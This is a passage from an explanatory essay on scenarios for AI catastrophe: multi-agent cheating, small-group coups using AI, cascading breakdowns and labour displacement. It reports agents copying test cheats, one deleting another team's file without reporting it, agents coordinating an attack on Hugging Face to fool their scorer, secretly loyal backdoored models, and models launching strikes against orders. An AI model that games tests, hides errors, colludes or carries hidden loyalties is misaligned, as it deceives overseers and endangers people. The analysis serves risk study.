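Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is weaker evidence of cause than the team experiments, because Vaid placed only one of the cheaters in each network. When the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. In a different experiment,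 cheating did carry over to a new problem in the same conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one.

### How much models differ

Most of Vaid's agents ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so their similarity may be weak evidence about a world with many different models. Other OpenAI models also copied accepted cheats, though some did so less often. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

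The AI security startup Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
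|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Google's models are spread across most of the range, so knowing who made a model isn't enough to predict how it will behave. The ranking can also depend on the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in a set of cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one.

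These differences suggest that models from different developers won't always fail together, which is reassuring about the threshold. But Gray Swan's figures are averages for each model, so they don't show whether the models cheat in the same situations, or what a model with a low rate would do after seeing others get away with cheating. The agents in Vaid's study also cheated at a low rate when they worked alone.

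### From cheating to seeking power

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more serious ones. Such cheating shows that telling a model not to do something may not be enough. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from MIRI, where Soares works, notes that agents sometimes break a rule while mentioning it in their written reasoning.

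The cheating Vaid describes doesn't show that the agents want power. It gained them only a passing score, and agents with a lasting aim of their own would probably not have become honest on the next problem. MIRI also cites a finding that 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, which suggests that models often see what they are doing as legitimate problem-solving.

Christiano's talk explains how training AI systems to seek high scores could still lead to a takeover. A system might start by flattering the people who rate it, then write code that fools their tests, and later falsify records to hide its errors. At each stage, people who notice will lower its score. This might teach the system to behave honestly, or to cheat only when nobody can catch it. In the extreme case, it might cheat by disempowering humanity, because people could then never go back and lower its score.

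Christiano thinks people may not see a steady progression towards that extreme, because any lesser cheat is a mistake if people eventually discover it. Falling rates of cheating are therefore good news only if developers can tell honesty from better concealment. Cheating learned in training may also spread to other behaviour. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that had learned to cheat this way went on to misbehave more seriously.

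In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test found ways to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, explains in *the hugging face attack surprised me* (2026) that most of the attackers were trying to learn how to fool the program that scored them. She thinks the behaviour had developed more than half of the way from the simple reward hacks of six months earlier to a full takeover. The agents weren't trying to take control of anything lasting, but they coordinated on a large scale, and this didn't require a hidden desire for power.

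Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on the test, so only a small fraction of them took part. Those agents were enough for a serious attack on one company but far too few to overpower everyone.

When a test result is worrying, researchers at Anthropic suggest asking whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way outside a test. The Hugging Face attack gives a partial answer to both questions, because the agents broke into a real company's systems while taking a test.

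### Would AI systems with different aims resist?

An advertising company's AI and an army's AI would have different jobs and owners, and probably different aims, so it isn't obvious why they would take over together. If an AI that ran a factory began to harm people, an AI working for a newspaper would have reason to report it, and one working for a regulator would have reason to bring a case. Neither would gain from letting the factory's AI become more powerful. AI systems might therefore keep one another in check, much as rival companies and countries do today. Businesses and governments would also introduce such systems over many years, which would give them time to learn from early failures.

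This is a good objection to the coordination scenario. It is weaker against the correlation scenario, because AI systems that compete with one another can still take power from humans, and might do so while keeping a balance of power among themselves.

In *Paths to failure*, O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues doubt that the balance would last. They argue that rivals cooperate when each has something the other lacks, but that an AI able to keep improving could acquire any skill it needed. It would then gain nothing by cooperating with weaker systems that had other goals, and the fastest-improving system would eventually dominate. If they are right, diversity prevents a takeover by a group but still leads to a takeover by one system. Like the usual argument for a single winner, theirs assumes that rivals can't keep up, and also that they don't unite against the leader.

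The usual reply to the diversity objection is that AI systems with different jobs may be much less diverse than they look. A newspaper, a regulator and a factory might all use copies of one model, and those copies might share a goal. Different models may have similar flaws because they were trained in similar ways. Even if the systems had nothing else in common, human oversight might get in the way of all their goals, and a war or disaster could give them all a chance to act against it at the same time.

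AI systems with a shared interest might not act on it. An agent might do better by exposing the others and collecting a reward, or by letting the others take the risks. In the Hugging Face attack, though, Cotra found that agents didn't leave the work to others, and that some gave up their own chance of passing the test to help the group. These agents all came from one company, so this is better evidence about similar agents than about rivals.

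Vaid's results offer some support for relying on dissenters. In networks where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% where honest agents stayed silent. But in one team experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning when the system had already accepted the cheat they saw, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. An honest AI system may therefore be able to stop others from joining in if it speaks up early and somebody acts on the warning.

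The number of failures a takeover would need thus depends heavily on how often different developers' models go wrong together. All of Vaid's live teams used a single model, so those experiments can't show how often this happens. Researchers could repeat them with teams that mix models from several companies, and record whether the honest models report the cheating, ignore it or join in.

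## Seizure of power by a small group using AI

People could also take over a country with AI systems that do exactly as they are told. The plotters might be a president who won't leave office, a group of generals, or the executives of an AI company. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, covers armed coups, elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their power, and groups that use AI to build their own armed force.

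A coup has always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to occupy the ministries, officials have to carry out the new orders, and engineers have to keep the power on. Any of them can refuse, so each person who goes along with the plot counts as one failure. The scenario has a threshold condition, meaning that it needs enough of these failures but not all of them, because plotters need only some of a country's soldiers and officials. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army did not intervene. Each job that an obedient AI system takes over lowers the threshold, because the plotters have one fewer person to persuade.

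### Twenty cooperators or three

Suppose a plot needs twenty particular people, each of whom independently agrees to take part with probability 0.8, and a single refusal ruins it. The plot succeeds with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01. If AI systems do the work of seventeen of them, only three people have to agree, and the probability rises to 0.8³, or about 0.51, even though each of the three is as likely to refuse as before.

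A refusal protects the country this well only if it stops the plot. If people who refuse keep quiet, and the plotters can approach 25 people to find the 20 they need, the plot succeeds with probability 0.62, even without AI. An official who raises the alarm therefore protects the country far more than one who quietly resigns.

It is unrealistic to assume that people facing a coup decide independently whether to refuse, because they watch one another. Refusing alone is dangerous, while joining a coup that seems to be winning is fairly safe. Soldiers in one unit also hear the same orders and broadcasts, and a leader who plans ahead will promote loyal people beforehand. Resignations can also leave a group more loyal to its leader. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes an imagined robotics company that drifts into conflict with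 its own government. Employees who side with the government leave, so the company keeps the people most willing to follow it.

Suppose half of all plots look likely to succeed, and each person goes along with those with probability 0.98. The other half look doubtful, and each person goes along with those with probability 0.62, so the average is still 0.8.

| People who must agree | Independent decisions | Decisions that depend on how the plot looks |
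|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In the last column, relying on twenty people gave little protection even without AI, and AI less than doubles the plotters' chances. On these numbers, AI makes the biggest difference where officials judge for themselves, so countries with independent-minded armies and civil services have the most protection to lose.

### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

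Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a few people could get the AI help they need. In the simplest, a government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems openly built to obey its leader, even when the orders are illegal.

An AI system might also be secretly loyal to someone, such as an executive at the company that trained it, while appearing to follow the law. Once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next. The armed forces might then buy and install such a system, believing it to be law-abiding.

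The third way is exclusive access to the strongest AI capabilities, such as planning, hacking, persuasion or weapons design. Plotters would normally have to recruit experts in these fields, any of whom might inform on them. A few executives with sole use of a far superior model could run thousands of copies of it instead of recruiting anyone.

Different checks have to fail in each case:

| Mechanism | In the AI company | In the government and armed forces | Elsewhere |
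|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | Developers agree to train systems that obey illegal orders | Military lawyers and buyers accept them, and legislators let one person command them | Courts don't step in, or step in too late |
| Hidden loyalty | Security staff and reviewers miss the tampering | Acceptance tests miss it too | Outside auditors miss it or never get access |
| Exclusive access | Colleagues and the board don't notice or stop the misuse | Regulators don't know what the best model can do | Rival developers are too far behind to help defend |

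A small group could gain control of AI systems that are openly loyal to it without deceiving the legislature. During a war, legislators might decide that fast obedience matters more than the risk of a coup. If the loyalty is hidden, it has to go undetected in every test, but perhaps only one or two people at the AI company would need to introduce it.

Replacing seventeen people with copies of one AI model also reduces seventeen separate chances of a refusal to one. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups. A model that refused about 98% of the time would protect the public as well as seventeen people who each had a 20% chance of refusing, since all seventeen would comply only about 2% of the time (0.8¹⁷ ≈ 0.02). But whoever controls the model's training can remove the refusal from every copy at once.

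### Mutiny and individual refusal

For ordinary reasons, governments may lower the threshold for a coup before anyone plans one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains that automation weakens two restraints that police, intelligence services and armies place on a government. They can overthrow a government that harms them or the part of the population they come from, or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organisations.

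The risk of mutiny could disappear before individual refusal stops mattering. If automated forces have 60% of a country's military strength and obey the leader, the human soldiers would lose even if all of them rebelled. Individual refusal would still matter at that stage, because the leader would need people for some tasks until machines could do those too. A country could therefore lose its protection against a coup while it still had a large human army.

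Kulveit and colleagues add that the public has historically had revolution as a last resort. With enough surveillance, a state could predict unrest and shut it down before it created any pressure. A state that no longer depends on its citizens' taxes would also have less reason to avoid angering them.

Governments still have reasons to automate. They fear falling behind other countries, AI may be cheaper than officials, and AI systems don't build their own power base or object on grounds of conscience. Kulveit and colleagues say this last advantage depends on someone successfully controlling the systems. A leader who seizes power with AI must trust it not to keep the power for itself.

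Some evidence suggests that such trust would be risky. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites simulations in which language models launched nuclear strikes contrary to their supervisor's commands. So AI systems may disobey, but in a way that would protect nobody. The simulations used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how today's models would behave.

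The number of people whose cooperation the group needs probably won't fall to zero soon. Automated forces need mechanics, data-centre staff and suppliers of chips and electricity. There may be fewer of them than there were soldiers, but some would be hard to replace, and a strike by them could stop the machines.

### Who commands military AI

In September 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of autonomous and robotic systems. According to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the command is meant to bring scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters. The Pentagon plans to name a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin operations by 1 October.

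None of this creates an army that obeys one person. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports plans for new military careers in autonomous warfare and for moving decisions closer to frontline units. The army, navy and other services will each set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The secretary's orders will still pass through many people before they reach the drones. The number worth tracking is how many of those people could stop an illegal order, because it may fall even if the number of staff grows.

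Congress is one of the checks, because a new command of this type needs a law. But the officials in charge of the project wrote in their November memo that if Congress doesn't pass one, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This may be a routine way to avoid delay, but it also means that much of the reorganisation could go ahead without Congress's approval.

Automation is reaching office work too. The Pentagon has begun a pilot programme that uses AI to manage the classification of military information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The stated purpose is to replace outdated procedures, but classification also determines which officials can find out about a plot, and therefore who has the chance to refuse to join it or to report it.

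In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Such rules depend on definitions, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) observes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

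Human authority over lethal force is a sensible protection against a misaligned or faulty system. It protects much less against a coup, because the person with that authority may be one of the plotters. A rule aimed at coups would require several people in different institutions to approve certain uses of force, especially inside the country, and would require the machines to reject orders without those approvals.

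### Suppliers and auditors as checks

An AI company can refuse to supply the AI that a plot to seize power needs. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows the limits of this check. Anthropic's contract barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and the company refused to relax those terms. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude.

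The courts have disagreed about this. In August, a judge in California called the label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld it 2–1 in a parallel case. The court considered Claude's built-in restrictions, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks.

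The majority has a point, since voters elected the president, not Anthropic. Executives who can switch off an army's software could also plot to seize power. But the case shows that a government can treat a model's refusals as a reason to buy another model.

The benefit of having several suppliers therefore depends on how many of their models the plotters need. Suppose that three people still have to agree, with probability 0.51 as before, and that each of three companies' models independently complies with probability 0.5. If the plotters need all three models, perhaps because one runs the drones, another the communications and another the intelligence work, they succeed with probability 0.51 × 0.5³, or about 0.06. If any one of the models can do everything, only one has to comply, and the probability rises to 0.51 × (1 − 0.5³), or about 0.45. Making suppliers easy to switch is good purchasing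 practice, but it lets the plotters use whichever model complies.

Audits are the main defence against hidden loyalties, and they are hard to do well. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with nuclear arms control. Inspectors under one treaty measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty has the same problem, but no such test exists for AI, and methods for examining a model's internal workings are not yet reliable enough to convince experts in general. Records of who used the strongest model, and for what, are much easier to check, so audits should work better against exclusive access.

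### From one country to the world

If a small group seizes one country, other countries can still shelter refugees, impose sanctions or fight back. For most countries, the result would be a national disaster rather than a global one, even if the new ruler's machines were completely obedient. It could also last a long time, because dictators have often fallen when their own forces abandoned them, and an automated force might never do that.

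A coup could become a global catastrophe if the captured country was strong enough to overpower all the others. Few countries could come close to that strength. The most likely are those with the leading AI companies, where the plotters might gain control of the best models along with the government. This scenario needs two failures, since the coup has to succeed and every rival country has to fail to stop the captured country from overpowering the rest.

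Rival states might act early to stop a group from seizing power. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which states sabotage any rival that makes a bid for AI dominance. One capable rival could be enough to stop the bid, but it would have to notice in time, and a coup inside a government might look like domestic politics until it was over. The sabotage could also start a war.

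A conflict could spread even if nobody was strong enough to rule the world. Critch and Tsimerman imagine a future in which a robotics company launches unauthorised attacks and the government responds with military force. Robotics companies in other countries take this as a precedent and begin fighting their own governments. They offer the story as an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows how one failed power grab could set off others.

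Small groups could also seize power separately in many countries. If governments bought similar automated police and armies, seizing power would require fewer people's cooperation everywhere at about the same time. Most of humanity might then lose its influence without a world government or a world war. Rival states would offer little protection against this, because each would have its own small group in charge.

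## Cascading breakdown of critical systems

A society could also collapse without anyone seizing power. In this scenario, AI contributes to many problems that society could cope with individually, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment. Together they weaken society until a moderate shock that it would once have absorbed causes it to collapse.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) introduced the distinction between decisive risks, which strike suddenly, and accumulative risks like this one. Vredenburgh uses this distinction against the four survival stories. Either kind of risk could end in a collapse from which humanity can't recover. The standard example of a decisive risk is a superintelligent AI that is asked to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk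 to climate change, where each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

In the paperclip story, a single AI system causes the harm, which can reach almost every part of society. In an accumulative scenario, many ordinary AI systems each disturb a few sectors, and the disturbances make one another worse. An error in one system may spread to others that build on its output, or a failed power station may overload others nearby. A disturbance can also reinforce itself, as when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with even more.

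Near a tipping point, even a small disturbance can change the whole system, much as a glass under growing pressure suddenly shatters. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate where society's tipping points are.

### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040, when AI runs much of daily life. Five kinds of harm have built up by then:

- Manipulation: deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible.
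- Insecurity: criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and people can't tell real documents and messages from fakes.
- Surveillance and eroded trust: democracies have adopted mass surveillance much as dictatorships have, and people change their behaviour because someone might be watching.
- Economic destabilisation: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into rival blocs led by the United States and China.
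- Infringement of rights: AI systems constantly gather personal data and subject some people to discriminatory profiling.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose power, and financial markets that were already unstable collapse. Riots break out, and false stories spread in earlier years deepen divisions and make it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors as conditions become more unusual. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

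The story shows how one harm could worsen another. It is less helpful for judging whether a moderate shock would be enough to cause collapse, because it starts with blackouts across three continents. Those would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier erosion added. A better test would be a story that started with a blackout in one region and gave a reason why it led to collapse in 2040, when the large blackouts of 2003 in North America and Europe did not.

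Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 quickly turned from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered and the same connections let countries share vaccines and supplies. The step from collapse to permanent collapse has the least support in this scenario, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step on a route to catastrophe doesn't automatically support the others.

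### The polycrisis model

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides a similar scenario into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms; those harms will interact, doing much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone; and the combined damage will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales assumes that at the outset no single actor dominates the world, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that AI agents don't pursue their goals insatiably.

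Kasirzadeh relies mostly on general ideas about complex systems, while Bales proposes that the harms interact because some of them reduce society's ability to deal with the rest. He gives four examples. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Responding to one harm can use up the people and money needed for others, as happened in British hospitals during Covid. Wealthy people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, which gives those with the most power less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

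This mechanism is plausible because the harms don't need to have anything in common. A cyberattack and a rise in unemployment may be unrelated, but the same government has to respond to both.

Bales describes three main routes to catastrophe: a few people, companies or countries gain extreme power, people hand most decisions to AI systems and can't take them back, or AI systems seize control of a society too disorganised to resist. Sudden collapse appears only in a footnote, which mentions that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war. If Bales is right, a polycrisis may matter mostly because it makes other scenarios easier. One AI system might then be enough for a takeover that would otherwise have needed several.

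Bales sets AI's benefits aside and admits that harms can offset one another, for example when a dramatic accident leads to regulation that prevents other accidents. This approach is a sensible way to explore how things could go badly wrong, but it can't show how likely that is. He claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to investigate.

### When one failure overloads the rest

The formula for at least k of n failures assumes that k stays the same, but k can change from month to month if failures interact.

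Suppose that ten power lines serve a city and share its demand equally. Each line can carry 100 megawatts and shuts down if its load goes above that. Let L be the total demand, n the number of lines and c the capacity of each. After j lines have failed, each of the others carries L/(n − j), and the city keeps its power as long as this is no more than c. The number of failures needed for a blackout is therefore

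k = ⌊n − L/c⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

When demand is 600 megawatts, each line carries 60. If one fails, the other nine carry about 67 each and keep working. When demand is 950 megawatts, each line carries 95. If one fails, the other nine would have to carry about 106 each, so they all shut down.

The last column of the table gives the chance of a blackout if each line has an independent 5% chance of failing by itself during the year and nobody repairs failed lines before the year ends.

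| Demand (megawatts) | Load on each line | Failures needed | Chance of a blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 60 | 5 | 0.00006 |
| 700 | 70 | 4 | 0.001 |
| 800 | 80 | 3 | 0.0115 |
| 900 | 90 | 2 | 0.086 |
| 950 | 95 | 1 | 0.40 |

Raising demand by 58% makes a blackout more than six thousand times as likely, although no line has become less reliable. Testing the lines one at a time would not reveal the added risk. The extra demand changes the condition for a blackout from a threshold number of line failures to any single failure.

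A blackout at 950 megawatts takes down all ten lines, but one failure is enough to start it. Someone who counted the failures afterwards might wrongly conclude that ten things had to go wrong. The failures are strongly correlated because one line's failure leads to another's, not because the lines share a flaw. Cheating spread between the agents in Vaid's experiments in a somewhat similar way.

The order of events can also matter. Suppose demand is 800 megawatts, so a blackout requires three line failures, and repair crews normally fix a line within a week. If a cyberattack permanently disables the crews and one line then fails in each of the next three months, the third failure blacks out the city. If the same four events happen but the cyberattack comes last, the crews repair each line in time, and all ten lines are working when the attack happens.

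Society's problems are also harder to count than power lines. Bales points out that one could count disinformation spread on Monday and on Tuesday as separate harms, although nobody would find that useful. Saying that society can survive four harms but not five would mean little without a rule for dividing them up. It would be better to measure how much slack society has left.

### Software vulnerabilities in 2026

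Cybersecurity is already under strain. By mid-November 2026, organisations that track software vulnerabilities had published more than 100,000 that year, over twice the total for 2025. Loupia (2026) reports this count in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*. It comes from the security company VulnCheck, which thinks researchers used AI to help find most of the vulnerabilities.

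Attackers use only about 1.4% of these flaws, or 1,363, according to VulnCheck figures cited by Cornelißen (2026) in *100.000 CVEs*. That share has stayed about the same, so the number of flaws attackers use has grown with the total. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a narrower list of flaws that attackers have used. Additions to that list rose by 37% while published flaws rose by 105%, according to Hinton (2026) in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.

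Fixing flaws can take much longer than finding them. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for flaws in important software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined the project's public ledger. By 2 November, the ledger listed 37,966 findings, 217 of them marked as fixed. In the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

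The true gap is probably smaller. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco use Anthropic's model on their own software, and that the ledger leaves out the flaws these companies fix quietly. VulnCheck found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed, which suggests the ledger is out of date.

Even so, the people who maintain software clearly have much more to do. Microsoft's monthly security releases covered about 100 flaws on average before June and 1,415 in October. Maintainers also spend time on bad reports. Those of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanning service and confirmed only six, all of low severity.

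None of this shows that a collapse is approaching. Many of the flaws were in old code long before anyone reported them, and finding a flaw gives defenders a chance to fix it. The total also grew partly because more organisations are now allowed to issue vulnerability records, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities. For that reason, the site does not calculate the share of published vulnerabilities that are exploited, which is a good reason not to read much into the steady 1.4%.

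The figures also don't measure damage. An attacker might use one flaw to break into a single office and another to shut down a hospital network. Bales cites the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, which cost £92 million and was very far from a national collapse. To find out whether critical systems are becoming fragile, researchers would need to know whether an outage at one organisation now disrupts more of the others than it used to and whether recovery takes longer, which a count of vulnerabilities doesn't show.

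### Repair, redundancy and adaptation

An accumulative scenario needs damage to build up faster than people repair it, so the speed of attacks matters as much as their number. According to VulnCheck's figures in Cornelißen, the median time between the publication of a flaw and its first use by attackers, for flaws that attackers did use, fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. A company that took 100 days to install updates would have been in time for more than half of those flaws in 2025 but for fewer than half in 2026.

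Redundancy can help a great deal. If the city with a demand of 950 megawatts builds an eleventh power line, a blackout takes two failures instead of one, and the yearly chance of a blackout falls from 0.40 to 0.10. But spare capacity looks wasteful in years when nothing fails. If the city attracts new factories until each of the eleven lines carries 95 megawatts again, a single failure will be enough to cause a blackout, which will now affect more people. AI could encourage this if companies use it to run systems closer to their limits. It could equally help them notice overloaded systems and build spare capacity more cheaply.

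People also adapt under strain. A grid operator that loses one of its ten lines while carrying 950 megawatts can keep the other nine working if it cuts about 5% of demand quickly enough. Software maintainers have started to do something similar. Since October, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, where more people can help, and kept its private process for serious ones. CISA now sets US federal agencies' deadlines according to the danger a flaw poses, with as little as three days for the worst. The load may also ease. Hinton reports that researchers at Cisco's security unit Talos expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code.

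These responses are the best argument against the scenario, because small failures give people a warning and a reason to act. But they don't refute it, because Bales's four mechanisms are all ways society could lose the ability to respond, and maintainers with too many reports to read may miss the serious one. Adaptation also works best when the problem is easy to see. Software maintainers can count the reports in their queue, but there is no agreed way to measure lost trust in government.

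Kasirzadeh proposes building such measures in response to those who find the scenario too complicated to predict. She suggests a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share what they learn, along with computer simulations of how harms combine. Until someone does this, the scenario is hard to test, because almost any bad news could count as erosion and a society that hasn't collapsed could always be one shock away from collapse.

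### Which event was the failure?

Blaming a collapse on the final shock would be misleading when smaller shocks of the same kind had been harmless for years. People would probably blame it anyway, but by that reasoning every accumulative catastrophe has an any-failure condition, since there is always a last event that was enough at the time.

The collapse needed both the shock and the erosion, so asking whether it would have happened without a given event doesn't distinguish them. With demand at 950 megawatts, there would have been no blackout if the line hadn't failed or if demand had stayed at 600. But another shock would soon have come along. With a 40% chance of losing at least one line each year, the city has only about an 8% chance of getting through five years without a blackout. Preventing one line failure would delay the blackout, while reducing demand would make it very unlikely.

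Which failures to count also depends on the size of the shock. A storm that destroys five lines at once causes a blackout even at 600 megawatts, so it makes sense to count the storm as the failure. If the storm destroys only one line, the failures to count are the earlier decisions that used up the spare capacity. Kasirzadeh's attack on three continents may be closer to the five-line storm, which would make her story more decisive than she intends.

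For an accumulative scenario, the useful measure is the size of the shock that society can still withstand. Stress tests like those Vredenburgh suggests could estimate this for particular systems, such as a country's hospitals or payment networks, even if people disagreed about which harm had weakened those systems.

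## Economic displacement of human labour

Kasirzadeh and Bales treat unemployment as one harm among several. Unemployment could also cause a catastrophe by itself if AI did most paid work more cheaply than people could, and people lost their incomes and the influence that comes with them. This could happen without any attack, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

The unit here is a firm, and a firm fails when it replaces most of its workers with AI. This may be a sound business decision that benefits customers, and it counts as a failure only because many such decisions might add up to a disaster.

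In a country with 100 million workers, a firm that dismisses all 10,000 of its staff removes 0.01% of the jobs. Other employers can hire those people, and the firm's sales barely suffer, because other firms pay the wages of nearly all its customers. If firms that together employ 80 million workers dismiss all their staff, few employers remain to hire anyone, and most customers have lost their wages. The scenario therefore has a threshold condition with a high k, and a large employer counts for more than a small one.

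Unemployment depends as much on how quickly people find new jobs as on how many are dismissed. If a share s of workers lose their jobs each month and a share h of jobless people find one, the jobless share of the workforce settles at s/(s + h). With s at 1% and h at 24%, it is 4%. If s stays at 1% but h falls to 4%, the jobless share rises to 20%, and if h falls to 1%, it rises to 50%.

Mass replacement of workers would not be enough to cause a catastrophe. New work must also fail to appear, income from ownership and public payments must fail to replace wages, and governments must fail to respond while voters can still force them to. In a fault tree, these failures and the threshold for firms all feed one AND gate.

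### How firms can act together without an agreement

Firms that act by agreement have to communicate, which leaves evidence, and their plan may collapse if a few back out. Firms that respond to the same incentive don't need to communicate or trust one another. Carlsmith draws the same distinction between AI agents that coordinate and agents whose failures are merely correlated.

Suppose each firm switches to AI once AI costs less than its workers for the same output. Some firms would switch when AI costs $40 for an hour's worth of work, and others only when it costs $5. If the cost halves every T months, the time between the first switch and the last is

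T × log₂(40/5) = 3T.

All the firms switch within three years if the halving time is a year, and within one year if it is four months, even if they are in different countries and have never heard of each other.

Competition adds to the pressure. Suppose a firm sells a product for $100, spends $60 on wages and $35 on other expenses to make it, and can replace the workers with AI for $30. If rivals switch to AI, they cut their price to $75. The table shows the firm's profit on each item.

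| | Rivals keep their workers | Rivals switch to AI |
|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps its workers | $5 | −$20 |
| The firm switches to AI | $35 | $10 |

Switching makes the firm $30 better off whatever its rivals do. Once all the firms have switched, $30 of the $60 that used to go to workers goes to the AI supplier, $25 goes to customers through the lower price, and $5 goes to the firm as extra profit. Former workers with no income gain little from the lower price.

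These firms have no agreement with each other, so a competition authority has no cartel to break up. A pact to keep human workers would be fragile, because any member could leave and undercut the others. A tax on AI or a wage subsidy would work better, since it would change every firm's incentive at once.

Real firms will probably switch less uniformly than in these examples, because some have customers who prefer people or are subject to rules that require people. Genre and Parpais reported on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mostly in support functions. The firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. Many firms are moving in the same direction, but they are far from replacing most of their staff.

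### Four pressures to replace workers

Kulveit and colleagues describe four reasons for firms to adopt AI. Competitive pressure is the most familiar, and they expect it to lead firms to automate decisions as well as routine tasks. If AI becomes better and faster than people at choosing investments or suppliers, a company that makes a person approve each choice will fall behind one that doesn't. The managers who decided to automate could then lose their own jobs to automation.

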